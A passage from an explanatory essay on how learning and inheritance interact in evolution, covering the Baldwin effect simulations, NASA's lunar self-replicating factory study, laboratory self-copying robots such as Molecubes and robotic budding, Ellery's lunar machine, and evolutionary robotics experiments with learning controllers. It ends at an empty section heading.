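Researchers can set the conditions in which a population evolves, so they don't have to guess what its ancestors experienced. Fruit flies suit this method because they breed quickly and can learn. Researchers can control what the flies experience for many generations and then test their descendants. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens used this method because there were "few hard facts about how learning evolves", as they wrote in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (2009). The *experimental evolution of cognition* page on Dunlap's laboratory site, Cognition on the Wing, describes the aim as testing how change, and the reliability of what animals perceive, affect the evolution of both learning and innate preferences.

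In later experiments, Dunlap and Stephens asked why animals learn some associations more easily than others. Rats readily connect a taste with sickness, and sights and sounds with an electric shock. Biologists call this *prepared learning*. Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of flies. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what animals know at birth, says the results supported the idea that the reliability of such associations in a species' past shapes what it can learn. In a 2014 news item from her university, UMSL, Dunlap criticised earlier explanations for relying only on hindsight.

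The simple model above treats inheritance and learning as alternatives, but in prepared learning they work together. A fly inherits a tendency to notice one kind of signal and learns from experience what the signal means. The laboratory lost its evolved flies when it shut down during the pandemic, so further results will have to come from existing data.

### How learning can guide evolution

Learning can also affect what a population later inherits, even if no learned information enters the genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this in 1896, and it is now called the *Baldwin effect*. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* separates it into two stages. At first, learning lets an animal with an incomplete instinct fill in the missing part, so the incomplete instinct is useful and can spread. But learning has disadvantages, so if the environment stays the same, selection gradually replaces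 what animals learn with what they inherit.

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, built the first computer simulation of the effect. They imagined an organism with a neural network of 20 possible connections, in which only one arrangement is useful, by convention the one with all 20 connections present. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible arrangements, and having 19 connections right is worth no more than having none right. Selection therefore cannot favor one arrangement over another until the complete solution turns up by chance.

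Each individual had 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene marked 1 made the connection present, 0 made it absent, and ? left it to learning. In the first generation, half the genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0, assigned at random. Each generation of 1,000 individuals then went through these steps:

- Every individual had up to 1,000 learning trials. In each trial it set its ? connections at random, and it stopped if it found the useful arrangement.
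- An individual that succeeded after i trials received a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000. This gives 20 to an individual born with all the right connections, and 1 to an individual that never succeeds.
- Fitter individuals were more likely to become parents. Each child received some of its genes from one parent and the rest from the other. If a parent had learned the right setting for a ?, the child still inherited only the ?.

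An individual with even one 0 can never succeed. One with ten 1s and ten ?s has 1,024 combinations to try and about a 62% chance of finding the right one. Its average fitness is about 7.9. The average rises to about 11.6 with eleven 1s and about 15.2 with twelve. With learning, fitness rises gradually as individuals inherit more 1s, instead of rising only when they inherit the full solution, so selection can favour individuals that inherit just part of it.

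Progress was slow at first. Only about three of the first 1,000 individuals had no 0s, and not all of those succeeded. Belew repeated the simulation in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* (1990) and found that early successes had little effect, because successful individuals usually mated with partners whose genes included 0s. Once two successful individuals happened to mate, their children could succeed too, and the whole population's composition changed within a few generations. In Houghton's short commentary on the simulation, *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024), the 0s were gone by about the 20th generation.

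After 50 generations in Hinton and Nowlan's run, about 55% of the genes were 1 and 45% were still ?. They explained that a few ?s barely reduce an individual's fitness. An individual with five ?s needs about 32 trials on average and has a fitness of 19.4 out of 20. This explanation fits Belew's runs, which settled at about 30% ?s, or six per individual. But it does not fully explain the 45%, or nine per individual, since replacing one of nine ?s with a 1 would raise average fitness by almost a third. Turney reports a longer run by Inman Harvey, in which the ?s kept declining for 500 generations but never vanished. Harvey attributed the remaining ?s to random mutation.

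### How much did learning help?

Hinton and Nowlan wrote that evolution without learning never solved the problem, and argued that even if a perfect individual appeared, mating would break up its genes and leave it with less than one perfect child on average. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) showed that this argument is wrong under Hinton and Nowlan's own rules. A perfect individual is 20 times as fit as the others. If it mates 20 times with random partners, it leaves on average 20/19 perfect children, slightly more than one, so its genes spread.

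They also ran the simulation without learning. The perfect genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. This is roughly what chance predicts, because 150 generations of 1,000 individuals amount to 150,000 attempts at a one-in-a-million target. With a population of about 10,000, the perfect genotype took over almost every time. With 100,000, this took 28 generations on average, about as long as with Hinton and Nowlan's learners.

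Learning therefore helped but was not essential. Hinton and Nowlan's population carried out up to a million learning trials in each generation. Santos and colleagues' population reached the same result by producing 100,000 individuals per generation, so each additional individual replaced about ten trials. If building another machine takes more than ten times the resources of one trial by an existing machine, learning is the more efficient way for a replicator to search.

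The advantage also depends on having enough trials. With 30 connections instead of 20 and still only 1,000 trials, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Cooperation can also reward partial solutions. In place of learning, Houghton put individuals into random groups of four and counted a group as successful if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average number of 1s per individual rose quickly to 16, then much more slowly, because at that level a random group already has a 97% chance of success.

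It is unclear whether the Baldwin effect matters in nature. Santos and colleagues found no clear case in which selection had replaced a learned trait with an inherited one. A fruit fly experiment showed that learning can speed up genetic change in some circumstances and slow it down in others, but that is only part of what Baldwin proposed.

Hinton and Nowlan's learners also needed an unlearned ability to recognise the right arrangement when they found it. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledged that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. A learning machine likewise needs a test of success, which its designers have to supply or let evolve.

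### Where machines differ from organisms

Engineers can build machines whose inherited information was itself learned. The networks in Ellery and Eiben's lunar machines, for example, would learn their connections before release, so the released machines would start with those connections pre-specified. Zador suggests that the usual training of artificial networks could as well be called "supervised evolution" as "supervised learning", since it does much of what evolution does for animals.

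Machines can also pass on what they learn. Hinton and Nowlan explain why this would be hard for organisms even if some mechanism could rewrite their genes. The mechanism would have to work out which genetic change would produce the learned change in the brain through development, which is complicated and partly random. A machine whose description lists every connection strength avoids this problem because it can write the new values into the list. Storage need not prevent this. The list that is 600,000 times too long for the human genome would take up about 460 terabytes, which a few dozen large hard drives can hold, although a replicator on the Moon might have to make its own memory.

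If the description is a recipe, the problem returns, but engineers can solve it approximately. Shuvaev and colleagues did so by adjusting their small network to reproduce what the large one had learned. They call this "a form of Lamarckian evolution" and note that it is biologically unrealistic. It is less exact than direct copying, but that can be an advantage. Direct copies of their simulated animal kept the odd ways of moving that the original had learned, which slowed the copies down when gravity changed.

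Machines could also pass what they learn to machines other than their offspring. Belew added a simple form of culture to Hinton and Nowlan's simulation to represent knowledge that outlasts an individual but changes faster than genes do. Machines could share knowledge more directly by sending each other their connection strengths.

Finally, designers can correct a description without waiting for selection, if they notice the change in the environment and can still reach the machines. In the illustrative model, with c = 0.05 and k = 0.2, fixed behaviour does better than learning as long as corrections arrive within four generations. Faster reproduction shortens this deadline, from four years for machines that reproduce once a year to four days for machines that reproduce once a day.

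## How have replicators with complete instructions been designed and built?

Engineers have built robots that assemble copies of themselves, but only from modules that people had made. Replicators that would start from raw materials exist only as designs, the most detailed of which are for the Moon. Designers write the program for all of these machines in advance, but the machines differ in what else people supply and in what they have to sense for themselves.

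### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 NASA study planned a factory that could grow on the Moon without workers there. In *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), the team proposed an automated factory that could duplicate itself and that people could control and reprogram remotely.

One of the team's two designs starts from a "seed" of 100 tonnes, which robots unpack into a circular factory 120 metres across. Mining robots bring in lunar soil. Chemical plants extract the useful elements, other machines turn these into parts, and assembly robots fit the parts together. A roof of solar cells supplies the power.

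The seed's mass of 100 tonnes and its replication time of one year were working assumptions. Freitas and Gilbreath explain that four Apollo missions could land roughly that mass, and that some of the equipment could not be much smaller. For example, the smallest practical plant for extracting elements with acid would weigh about a tonne. If setting up takes a year and the number of seeds then doubles every year, there are N seeds after T = 1 + log₂ N years. Ten years would give 2⁹ = 512 seeds. The team counted each of these working years as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory is in darkness for half of each month.

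### How detailed the description must be

The NASA team suggested measuring the difficulty of replication by the length of the shortest program that can carry it out. *Theoretical Background* explains that a machine that could build itself from a hot gas of mixed atoms would need a description of its structure down to the atom, while one that finds finished parts needs to know only where to get each part and where to put it. The team quoted an estimate of about a million bits for von Neumann's automaton and thought a factory starting from lunar soil would need at most about 10¹² bits.

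A more detailed estimate came to 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which the team thought was probably too high:

| What the bits describe | Billions of bits |
|---|---|
| Map of the landing site | 100 |
| Machines that make parts | 100 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 40 |
| Central computer | 16 |
| Fixed assembly robots | 10 |
| Chemical plants | 3 |
| Everything else | about 3 |

More than a third of the description is a map of a single site. A spacecraft would survey the site from orbit before the seed landed, recording details as small as a metre. The map would largely determine where the robots built the factory, but they would check it against the ground before choosing the exact spot. A second factory beside the first could use the same map, but a factory at a remote site would need a new map, so even a perfect copy of the parent's description would be incomplete there.

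According to Freitas and Merkle, the team aimed for a factory that could supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily all its own information. People on Earth could operate the machines directly, or the factory's computer could handle routine work under their supervision. Freitas and Merkle see direct operation from Earth as a forerunner of the broadcast architecture.

### Closure on paper

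The team divided closure into matter, energy and information. A factory has information closure if it can direct every step of its own construction. Matter closure is harder to plan for, because the machine that makes a part has its own parts, which may require more machines.

Whether this chain ends depends on how many new parts each part requires. Suppose a design starts with P parts, and making each part requires x new ones on average. The total is P(1 + x + x² + …), which equals P/(1 − x) if x is less than 1 and is infinite otherwise. With x = 0.5 the number of parts doubles, and with x = 0.9 it grows tenfold. Human industry as a whole makes all its own machines, so some finite set of machines is enough. The team did not know how small such a set could be.

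The team calculated how much soil a factory must process per kilogram of product. For a given element, the amount is R = O/(E × I), where O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2% of the soil in the Moon's dark plains. If half the product's mass is iron, R is 0.5/(0.93 × 0.132), or about 4 kilograms of soil. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a product that is 1% copper would need about 750 kilograms.

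The rarest necessary element therefore determines how much soil the factory must dig. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would have to process 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Both could obtain 90% of their materials from 14 kilograms of soil or less. The team concluded that for many designs, it might be cheaper to import the last 5–10% from Earth. These imports, which engineers call "vitamin parts", might include microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

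These calculations show that the Moon has the right elements, not that a factory could turn them into every part in sufficient numbers and fast enough. To find out, the team proposed building replicators on Earth in four phases:

- *Phase A:* A robot builds a duplicate from supplied parts, copies its own program into the duplicate and switches it on. The duplicate must then do the same, which the team called the "Fertility Test".
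- *Phase B:* The robot also builds useful products from supplied parts.
- *Phase C:* The robot receives only metal bars, sheets and similar stock, and has to make the parts. It must also make the machines that make the parts.
- *Phase D:* The system receives only soil and ore.

NASA did not take the project forward, according to *More Recent Developments*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history. The robots that other groups have built since then don't fully meet even the requirements of Phase A.

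### Molecubes

*Self-Reproducing Machines*, a 2005 paper in *Nature* by Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Cornell University, presented a robot that copies itself. The robot is a stack of fist-sized plastic cubes called Molecubes. Each cube contains a microprocessor, a motor and electromagnets, as Weiss reported in *Science News*, and its two halves swivel against each other along a diagonal cut. This lets the stack bend, and by switching its magnets it can pick up a loose cube and put it down elsewhere.

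A robot made of four stacked cubes built a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, and the unfinished copy helped with the construction. Zykov and colleagues wrote that people intervened only to put new cubes at two "feeding" locations. Because these locations were fixed, the robot did not have to search for cubes. According to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*, the robots drew power from plates in the floor, and sensors detected when a new cube had been attached.

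The parent did not have to pass on any instructions either, because every cube already contained the complete program for replication, as The Engineer's *Replicating robots* explains. In von Neumann's terms, the robot had a constructor but did not need a copier, since people had already copied the program into each cube. If someone changed the program in the parent's cubes, the offspring would not inherit the change, because the new cubes would still contain the original. In Phase A, by contrast, the parent has to copy its program into the offspring.

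### Copying from randomly moving parts

Later in 2005, Saul Griffith and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a replicator that did not need its parts in known places. Small robotic blocks floated on a cushion of air above a table, and the table shook to move them at random. Each block had hooks, sensors to identify its neighbours and a program, according to *Machines making other machines* (2005). The blocks were yellow or green and formed strings of five, such as yellow-green-green-yellow-yellow.

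Soft Machines' *Self-replicating (macro-)bots* describes how two blocks latch together when they collide the right way round, then separate again if the combination is wrong. The blocks detect errors by checking the colour of their neighbours, according to Live Science's *New 'Biological' Robots Build Themselves*.

Checking each joint becomes more important as strings get longer. Suppose each block has a 10% chance of being wrong and nothing corrects the errors. A string of five blocks would be right 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, but a string of 50 only about 0.5%.

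Penrose's blocks joined correctly because of their shapes, whereas Griffith's used sensors and a program that people had put into every block in advance. Griffith's blocks had no control over which block would arrive next, but they could follow a fixed rule instead of learning because the designers knew every type of block that could arrive.

Griffith also considered how such strings could describe larger machines. In his thesis, *Growing Machines*, he proposed a system with four types of tile, each with seven internal states. It would copy a string of tiles and then fold the copy into a three-dimensional shape that depends on the tiles' order. This order would describe the machine and, unlike the Molecubes' program, pass from parent to offspring. According to Freitas and Merkle, Griffith was looking for the simplest units that could copy a string of instructions of any complexity.

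### Robotic budding

The newest physical replicator also comes from Lipson's group, now at Columbia University. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a module made of two triangular segments with two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules form a "trilobite" robot, and five form a "seal".

To reproduce, a seal collects five loose modules one after another. The new modules start flat and fold into a second seal while still attached to the first. The two robots then pull apart with a programmed sequence of movements. The parent keeps its original modules and the offspring consists entirely of new ones, which is why Zhang and colleagues compare the process to budding instead of cell division.

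A graph represents each robot by showing which modules are connected. Parent and offspring must have the same graph, but this is not sufficient, because the flat modules have the same graph as the folded seal. A complete description must also specify the joint angles.

The modules lay scattered, without feeding stations, and a person steered the robot to them by watching it and sending one command at a time: step forward, turn left or turn right. The same person judged by eye whether the magnets had connected, since the robot had no sensor for this. One choice among three commands carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so a hundred commands would carry no more than 160 bits. That is little information, but choosing the right commands required someone who could see where the modules were.

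Zhang and colleagues report one successful demonstration with each type of robot. They have not yet tested whether an offspring can reproduce, which is what NASA's Fertility Test would require. They plan to replace the operator with automatic control based on sensors.

### Ellery's lunar machine

Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University, wants to build self-replicating machines from lunar rock. Because each machine would have to make its own electronics, he chose components simple enough to manufacture on the Moon, including some that computer designers abandoned decades ago. He aims to use the machines to produce large numbers of solar power satellites. Ellery and Eiben calculate that if each machine made two others in each of 13 generations, there would be about two million machines.

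The machine stores its program in *magnetic core memory*, which the Apollo spacecraft also used. This memory consists of small rings of ferrite, a magnetic material, with a grid of wires threaded through them. Each ring stores one bit as the direction of its magnetisation, which it keeps without power. To change a ring, the machine sends current through one wire in each direction of the grid. The combined magnetic field is strong enough to reverse the magnetisation only where the two wires cross.

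A 3D printer reads this program and prints the machine's control circuits. Ellery and Eiben compare the arrangement to a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The memory corresponds to the input tape, the printer to the device that reads and writes, and the printed circuit to the output.

Storing the NASA team's 272 billion bits in core memory would take 272 billion rings. At one milligram each, the rings alone would weigh 272 tonnes, nearly three times as much as NASA's entire seed. A machine with this type of memory would need a much shorter description or would have to receive part of it from elsewhere.

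The circuits would use vacuum tubes instead of transistors. In a vacuum tube, a hot piece of tungsten emits electrons, which travel to a nickel plate. A nickel grid between the two controls the flow. Tubes require only a few materials, all available on the Moon, but they are bulky, and even a simple processor has about 2,200 logic gates, the basic units of digital computing. A modern computer has hundreds of millions.

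Ellery and Eiben therefore chose analogue neural networks, in which voltages represent numbers directly. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by their weights, and switches on if the total is high enough. The printer would build the pre-trained weights into the circuit. Ellery and Eiben suggest a few hundred neurons might be enough, as they are for *C. elegans*. So far they have demonstrated two neurons, which steered a small robot around obstacles on a desk.

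Most of the materials would come from lunar minerals and meteorites. For example, heating the mineral ilmenite with hydrogen yields iron, titanium dioxide and water, and splitting the water recovers the hydrogen. The machine would still depend on salt from Earth, because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. Ellery and Eiben treat this dependence as a safeguard, since withholding the salt would stop replication.

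### The problem of adjusting the weights

Ellery and Eiben would fix the weights to keep behaviour predictable, but in an analogue circuit the weights are physical properties of the components, and no two printed components are exactly alike.

Small manufacturing errors can change how a robot behaves. Suppose a neuron is meant to make a robot turn when its right sensor reads at least 0.05 more than its left sensor. The neuron multiplies the right reading by 1 and the left by −1, then adds the results. If manufacturing errors change these weights to 1.04 and −0.96, two equal readings of 1 produce a total of 0.08, and the robot turns when it shouldn't.

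The description is correct and only the circuit built from it is wrong, so error-correcting codes would not help. The circuit needs adjusting, but a machine that can adjust its own weights could also learn. Ellery and Eiben call this a "quandary" and do not resolve it.

A possible compromise is to calibrate each circuit once and then lock it. The factory would feed in test signals, compare the outputs with the correct ones stored in the description, and adjust the weights until they matched. This differs from ordinary learning because the designers decide the right outputs in advance, and the only new information concerns that circuit's flaws. But the factory would need accurate test equipment, which it would also have to make. If each generation calibrated its instruments against its parent's, errors could accumulate. Components also change with age, so a locked circuit may not stay correct.

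Engineers could instead train the weights to tolerate variation, by changing them slightly at random during training and keeping only solutions that still work. This would avoid adjustment after manufacture only if the real errors stayed within the range tried during training. Digital circuits would avoid most of the problem because they treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, but Ellery and Eiben rejected them because a digital computer made of vacuum tubes would be too large.

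### Can designers foresee enough?

Taylor and Dorin doubt that complete instructions can work outside the laboratory. In *The Next Evolution*, they argue from decades of robotics experience that machines cope better with unknown environments if they can learn or evolve. They write that expecting a designer to foresee every situation is "simply not a viable alternative". The NASA team also wrote that a machine able to reproduce in largely unstructured surroundings would probably need "a certain amount of automatic or self-reprogramming".

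The argument is convincing for a machine that must work alone on unfamiliar ground. But a fixed program does not need a separate instruction for every situation, because it can contain rules that respond to what the sensors detect, as Griffith's blocks do. Training before release can also prepare a machine for situations that nobody has listed individually.

Engineers can also reduce the number of situations a machine will face. NASA's robots would level the ground and cover it with flat slabs of melted rock, and radio beacons would tell them their positions. Machines inside the factory would then handle known parts on a known floor. Konrad Zuse wanted to standardise the parts. In the early 1970s he worked on an assembly machine made of standard modules, but he abandoned it in 1974, apparently before it worked. *More Recent Developments* describes a later proposal by Will Langford and colleagues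 to build replicators from just 13 types of part.

Standardisation has limits, because something must first prepare the ground. Paving the site for NASA's seed would take a working year, and the mining and paving robots would always work at the edge of the known area. This burden shrinks relative to the size of a single factory as it grows, since a circular site with 100 times the area has an edge only ten times as long. But a copy sent to a distant site would face unfamiliar ground again. Machines can also wear out or break in unexpected ways, even with standard floors and parts.

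If learning is ruled out, people have to handle the surprises that a replicator's instructions don't cover. In the demonstrations so far, people have avoided most surprises by preparing the surroundings, as with the Molecubes, or by steering the robot, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Neither method has been tried on anything as complicated as a factory. Taylor and Dorin still expect designs built for control and reliability to become practical sooner than von Neumann's evolving machines, partly because such designs have less need to adapt.

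### Parts and materials

Achieving closure is a more immediate obstacle than handling unforeseen situations. In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery (2016) calls the need for nearly 100% closure the most critical issue. By Ellery and Eiben's 2019 talk, the 3D-printed motor was nearly complete, but the project team had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube.

Taylor and Dorin consider building a physical machine that can make all its own parts an unsolved problem, and they call full material closure "a distant dream". They write that 3D printers could not yet produce a complete robot, including its electronics, motors and power source, without help.

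Some designers therefore plan to reach closure gradually. In 2013, Philip Metzger and colleagues proposed starting with equipment that people operate from Earth and that cannot fully replicate, then making more of the parts on the Moon over time. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration*, a 2024 conference abstract, suggests launching a 10-tonne seed that grows to 100 tonnes before replicating. A smaller seed costs less to launch, but its instructions must also cover any machines that the full-sized factory needs and the seed lacks.

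The self-copying robots don't address the problem of closure, because people made every motor, magnet and computer chip in them. To start addressing it, engineers would have to attempt NASA's Phase C, in which a robot receives metal bars and sheets and has to make its own parts and the machines that produce them.

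## What do robots gain when they evolve and learn?

In research on evolved robots, a separate facility, run by people or machines, builds each robot from a description. The robots do not build one another, so researchers can study evolution and learning in physical machines without first achieving closure. In von Neumann's terms, the facility supplies the constructor, the copier and the controller, and the description covers only D, which can be any device. A mutation can therefore produce a useless robot but cannot damage the machinery that builds the next one.

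*Evolutionary robotics* uses evolutionary algorithms to design robots' bodies, their controllers or both. These algorithms test a set of candidate designs, then make new candidates by altering and combining the better ones. Eiben writes in *Real-World Robot Evolution* that most of this work has taken place in simulation, on controllers for bodies that never change. Eiben, Ellery's co-author on the lunar machine, wants physical robots to evolve as well. His example is a robot for monitoring a remote rain forest. Nobody knows in advance whether it should have legs, wheels or both, or whether it should be small enough to slip through the vegetation or heavy enough to crush it.

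### The evolve-build-learn cycle

Eiben and others proposed a life cycle for physical robots in 2013, which they called the *Triangle of Life*. It runs from the conception of a robot to the conception of its offspring:

- *Vary the genotype.* Software makes random changes to one parent's genotype, or mixes the genotypes of two parents.
- *Build the body.* The facility constructs the robot that the new genotype describes.
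- *Learn.* The newborn robot tries out different ways of controlling its body. It cannot reproduce yet.
- *Test.* Robots that perform well enough become adults. The facility removes the others and can reuse their parts.
- *Select parents.* The adults go to work, and those that perform best have the best chance of becoming parents.

Eiben's plan for a complete habitat of this kind, the *EvoSphere*, has a Robot Fabricator that builds the robots, a Training Facility where they learn and an Arena where the adults work. He insists on a central fabricator partly for safety, since people can shut it down.

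Building is the hardest step to automate. 3D printers could not make whole robots, so Eiben, Ellers and colleagues suggested in *Robot Evolution* (2021) that printers make only the body parts and robot arms add batteries, motors and other ready-made components from a store. The genotype then only has to specify which components to use and where to put them, so most of the information about how to make a robot is in the facility and its supplies.

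Robohub's *robot bodies and how to evolve them* contrasts an evolution factory with "smart matter", robots that would mate and replicate by themselves, without a facility. The Symbrion project pursued smart matter, with limited success. Its robots could join into larger bodies and separate again, but they could not reproduce.

### Why a new body has to learn

Even if both parents have controllers that suit their bodies, their offspring may not. A neural network controller needs inputs for the robot's sensors and outputs for its motors. In the robots that Le Goff, Buchanan and colleagues describe in *Morpho-evolution with learning using a controller archive as an inheritance mechanism* (2021), each sensor takes two inputs and each wheel or joint takes one output. A parent with one sensor and two wheels needs a network with two inputs and two outputs. A child with two sensors and three wheels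 needs four inputs and three outputs, so the parent's network will not fit. Moving a wheel to another part of the body can also make an old controller useless, even if the numbers of inputs and outputs stay the same.

Eiben notes that designers can install image processing or wireless communication in every newborn robot, whatever its shape. But walking and grasping depend on the body, so a robot with a new body has to learn them for that body.

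Learning is also much faster than building. Eiben estimates that a robot takes 12 hours to build, that a new controller takes 10 seconds to install, and that either needs a minute of testing. At those rates, one facility would take 501 days to build and test 1,000 robots, but less than a day to test 1,000 controllers in an existing robot. Building one robot takes as long as about 600 learning trials. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, each additional individual replaced only about ten trials, so if the same were true of robots, learning would be by far the faster way to search. The comparison is rough, because learning can improve how a robot uses its body but cannot give it a better one.

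### Evolution without learning

The earliest experiments on evolving physical bodies did not include learning. In a 2012 project, researchers evolved swimming robots called Tadros to test a hypothesis about early vertebrates. People built each generation by hand, which took days to weeks, so the team could run only a few short experiments.

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, automated most of the construction. A robot arm, which they called the "mother robot", glued cubes together into small robots. Some cubes were plain wood, and others contained a battery and a motor that swung one face back and forth.

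Each genotype was a recipe of one to five steps. In each step, the arm could turn the unfinished robot, pick up and turn another cube, and glue it on top. The genotype also set how far each motor swung and when. After construction, the arm placed the robot in a test area, where a camera measured how far it moved in a few seconds. The small robots had no sensors and did not learn. People took them apart afterwards.

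Brodbeck and colleagues ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, making 500 robots in all. About 96% of construction attempts succeeded. The table gives the average speed of the three fastest robots in the first and last generations.

| Surface | Motor settings | First generation (cm/s) | Last generation (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard floor | Evolved | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Carpet | Evolved | 1.3 | 2.9 |
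| Carpet | Fixed in advance | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Soft foam | Evolved | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Soft foam | Fixed in advance | 5.0 | 7.2 |

Speed increased in every experiment, so evolution can improve physical robots within 100 attempts even if no robot learns. The fastest robots on both carpet and foam had motor settings that the researchers fixed in advance, and only the bodies evolved.

Other conditions also differed in these comparisons, so they don't show that fixed settings are better. On carpet, the researchers fixed the swing at the largest available angle, while the evolving robots often started with smaller ones. They also built each evolving robot three times and used the middle result, but tested each robot with fixed settings only once, so a lucky run could inflate its result. On foam, the experiment with fixed settings started with successful genotypes from earlier experiments, and a person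 steadied robots that might have fallen during construction. The researchers also ran each experiment only once. The results do show that for a simple task on a known surface, a good setting chosen in advance can work at least as well as an evolved one.

The facility also limited what could evolve. The arm could not lift more than 550 grams, which ruled out robots with more than three motors. Software checked every new genotype and discarded those whose robots the arm could not build. About 19% of mutations to one-step recipes and 55% of mutations to three-step recipes failed this check. When Brodbeck and colleagues dropped the requirement that a robot stay upright throughout construction, a wider variety of bodies evolved. They concluded that limits on construction affected diversity more than the surface did.

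### The Robot Baby project

In *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies*, Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues (2017) took physical robots through a complete cycle that included learning. They started with two robots, a "spider" and a "gecko", made of 3D-printed blocks and motorised hinges. People assembled both by hand, and each took about a day to print and build.

Each motor followed a repeating curve that set its angle over time. The robots began with random curves and tried variations, while an overhead camera measured how far they moved. After about 30 trials, which took 20 to 30 minutes, they could cross their enclosure.

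To reproduce, a robot had to walk to a corner lit by red lamps, so only robots that had learned to walk could become parents. Two robots that reached the corner then agreed by radio to mate and sent their genotypes to a server, which mixed them. The team printed and assembled the offspring that the new genotype described.

The offspring inherited parts of their parents' body plans but none of their learned movements. Jelisavcic and colleagues chose this arrangement because a gait that suits a parent would probably need substantial changes to suit a child with a different body. Each generation therefore has to learn to move from scratch. Here, learning took only half an hour per robot, compared with a day of construction, but it also wore out the hardware, breaking an average of 1.5 motors per run.

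The project shows that the steps can work together, but it does not show that the robots improve. It produced one offspring, and each parent had only one possible mate, so there was no selection between robots. The team estimated that they could build at least six robots a day, and about 100 in a month, if the parts were printed ahead of time.

### A library of controllers

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, a collaboration between British and Dutch universities, set out to automate construction as well. By 2019 it had a fabricator in Bristol that could build robots from genotypes without human help. These robots vary more than earlier ones because the printer can make body frames of many shapes and a robot can have different numbers of wheels, joints and sensors. As a result, a parent's controller is less likely to fit its child.

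Le Goff and colleagues, who belong to the project, tested a solution in simulation. They kept an archive of the best controller found so far for each type of robot, with types defined by the number of sensors, wheels and joints. A newborn robot started learning from the controller stored for its type, or from random settings if there was none. The archive lets a robot benefit from the experience of an earlier robot that is not its parent.

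In one task, robots had 30 seconds to visit as many of 64 zones as they could. Evolution ran for 20 generations of 25 bodies, and each body had 200 learning trials. The best robots visited 26 to 28 zones with the archive and 22 to 24 without it. In another task, robots had to find a beacon in an open arena, and they succeeded after about four generations with the archive and six without it. When robots had to escape from a room with obstacles, the final results were about the same with or without the archive.

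In all three environments, robots that used the archive performed better than the others before they had learned anything themselves, but learning then improved both groups by about the same amount. The archive helped even though robots of the same type could have very different shapes, which suggests that a controller can suit a range of bodies.

Learning made a larger difference than the archive. Le Goff and colleagues also ran a version in which each robot tried 100 random controllers and kept the best, without building on earlier attempts. In that version, the best robots visited only eight or nine zones.

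The researchers also varied how they divided about 100,000 trials between learning and evolution. The final scores were similar with 100 to 400 trials per robot, and worse with 800. The choice would matter more in hardware. At Eiben's 12 hours per body, it would take 125 days to build the 250 bodies needed with 400 trials per robot, and 500 days to build the 1,000 needed with 100 trials per robot. Testing would take about 35 days in either case, at 30 seconds per trial.

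### Bodies that are easier to control

Evolution can make learning more effective even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues (2021), only the bodies evolved. They consisted of rigid parts joined by motorised hinges. Le Goff and colleagues explain that each newborn learned to control its body from scratch by *reinforcement learning*, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Eiben reports that the bodies became better at learning over the generations.

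Evolution favours bodies that are easier to control because selection acts on how well a robot performs after a limited period of learning. If two bodies could eventually perform equally well, the one that is easier to control will score higher when the period ends, and so leave more offspring. As in the Baldwin effect, learning influences what evolves without changing any genes directly. The resulting genotype encodes a body in which useful behaviour is easier to find, but not the learned behaviour itself.

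Learning can also change which kinds of body succeed. *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* compares ten runs of simulated robot evolution with learning and ten without. The robots that could learn evolved more limbs and more symmetrical bodies than those that could not. This may be because a body with many limbs is useful only to a robot that has time to practise.

### What offspring can inherit

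Robots in these experiments start life with different amounts of inherited information:

| What the newborn receives | Where its learning starts | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| A body plan only | Random settings | Enough trials to learn everything again |
| A body plan and the settings its parent was born with | Settings that have evolved but include nothing learned | A controller that fits the new body |
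| A body plan and the settings its parent learned | The parent's best behaviour | A controller that fits the new body, and a way to store what the parent learned |
| A body plan and a controller from an archive | The best behaviour of any earlier robot of the same type | A shared memory, and an earlier robot of that type |

Only the last two pass on learned information, either by Lamarckian inheritance from a parent or through an archive. None of these arrangements makes a robot quicker to build. Inherited learning can reduce the number of trials each robot needs, or let each robot achieve more with the same number.

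The main difficulty is writing the learned settings in a form that a different body can use. *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (Jelisavcic and colleagues, 2019) used a genotype containing several small networks that could generate a controller for any body, much like the compact descriptions that Shuvaev and colleagues later used. Each child received some of its parents' networks and improved them by learning. In 2023, Luo and colleagues instead passed on the learned connection strengths. According to *Machine Zygote* (2026), they used a reversible mapping between genotype and controller, so software could translate a learned controller back into the genotype. Both methods improved performance in unchanging environments.

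### When the environment changes

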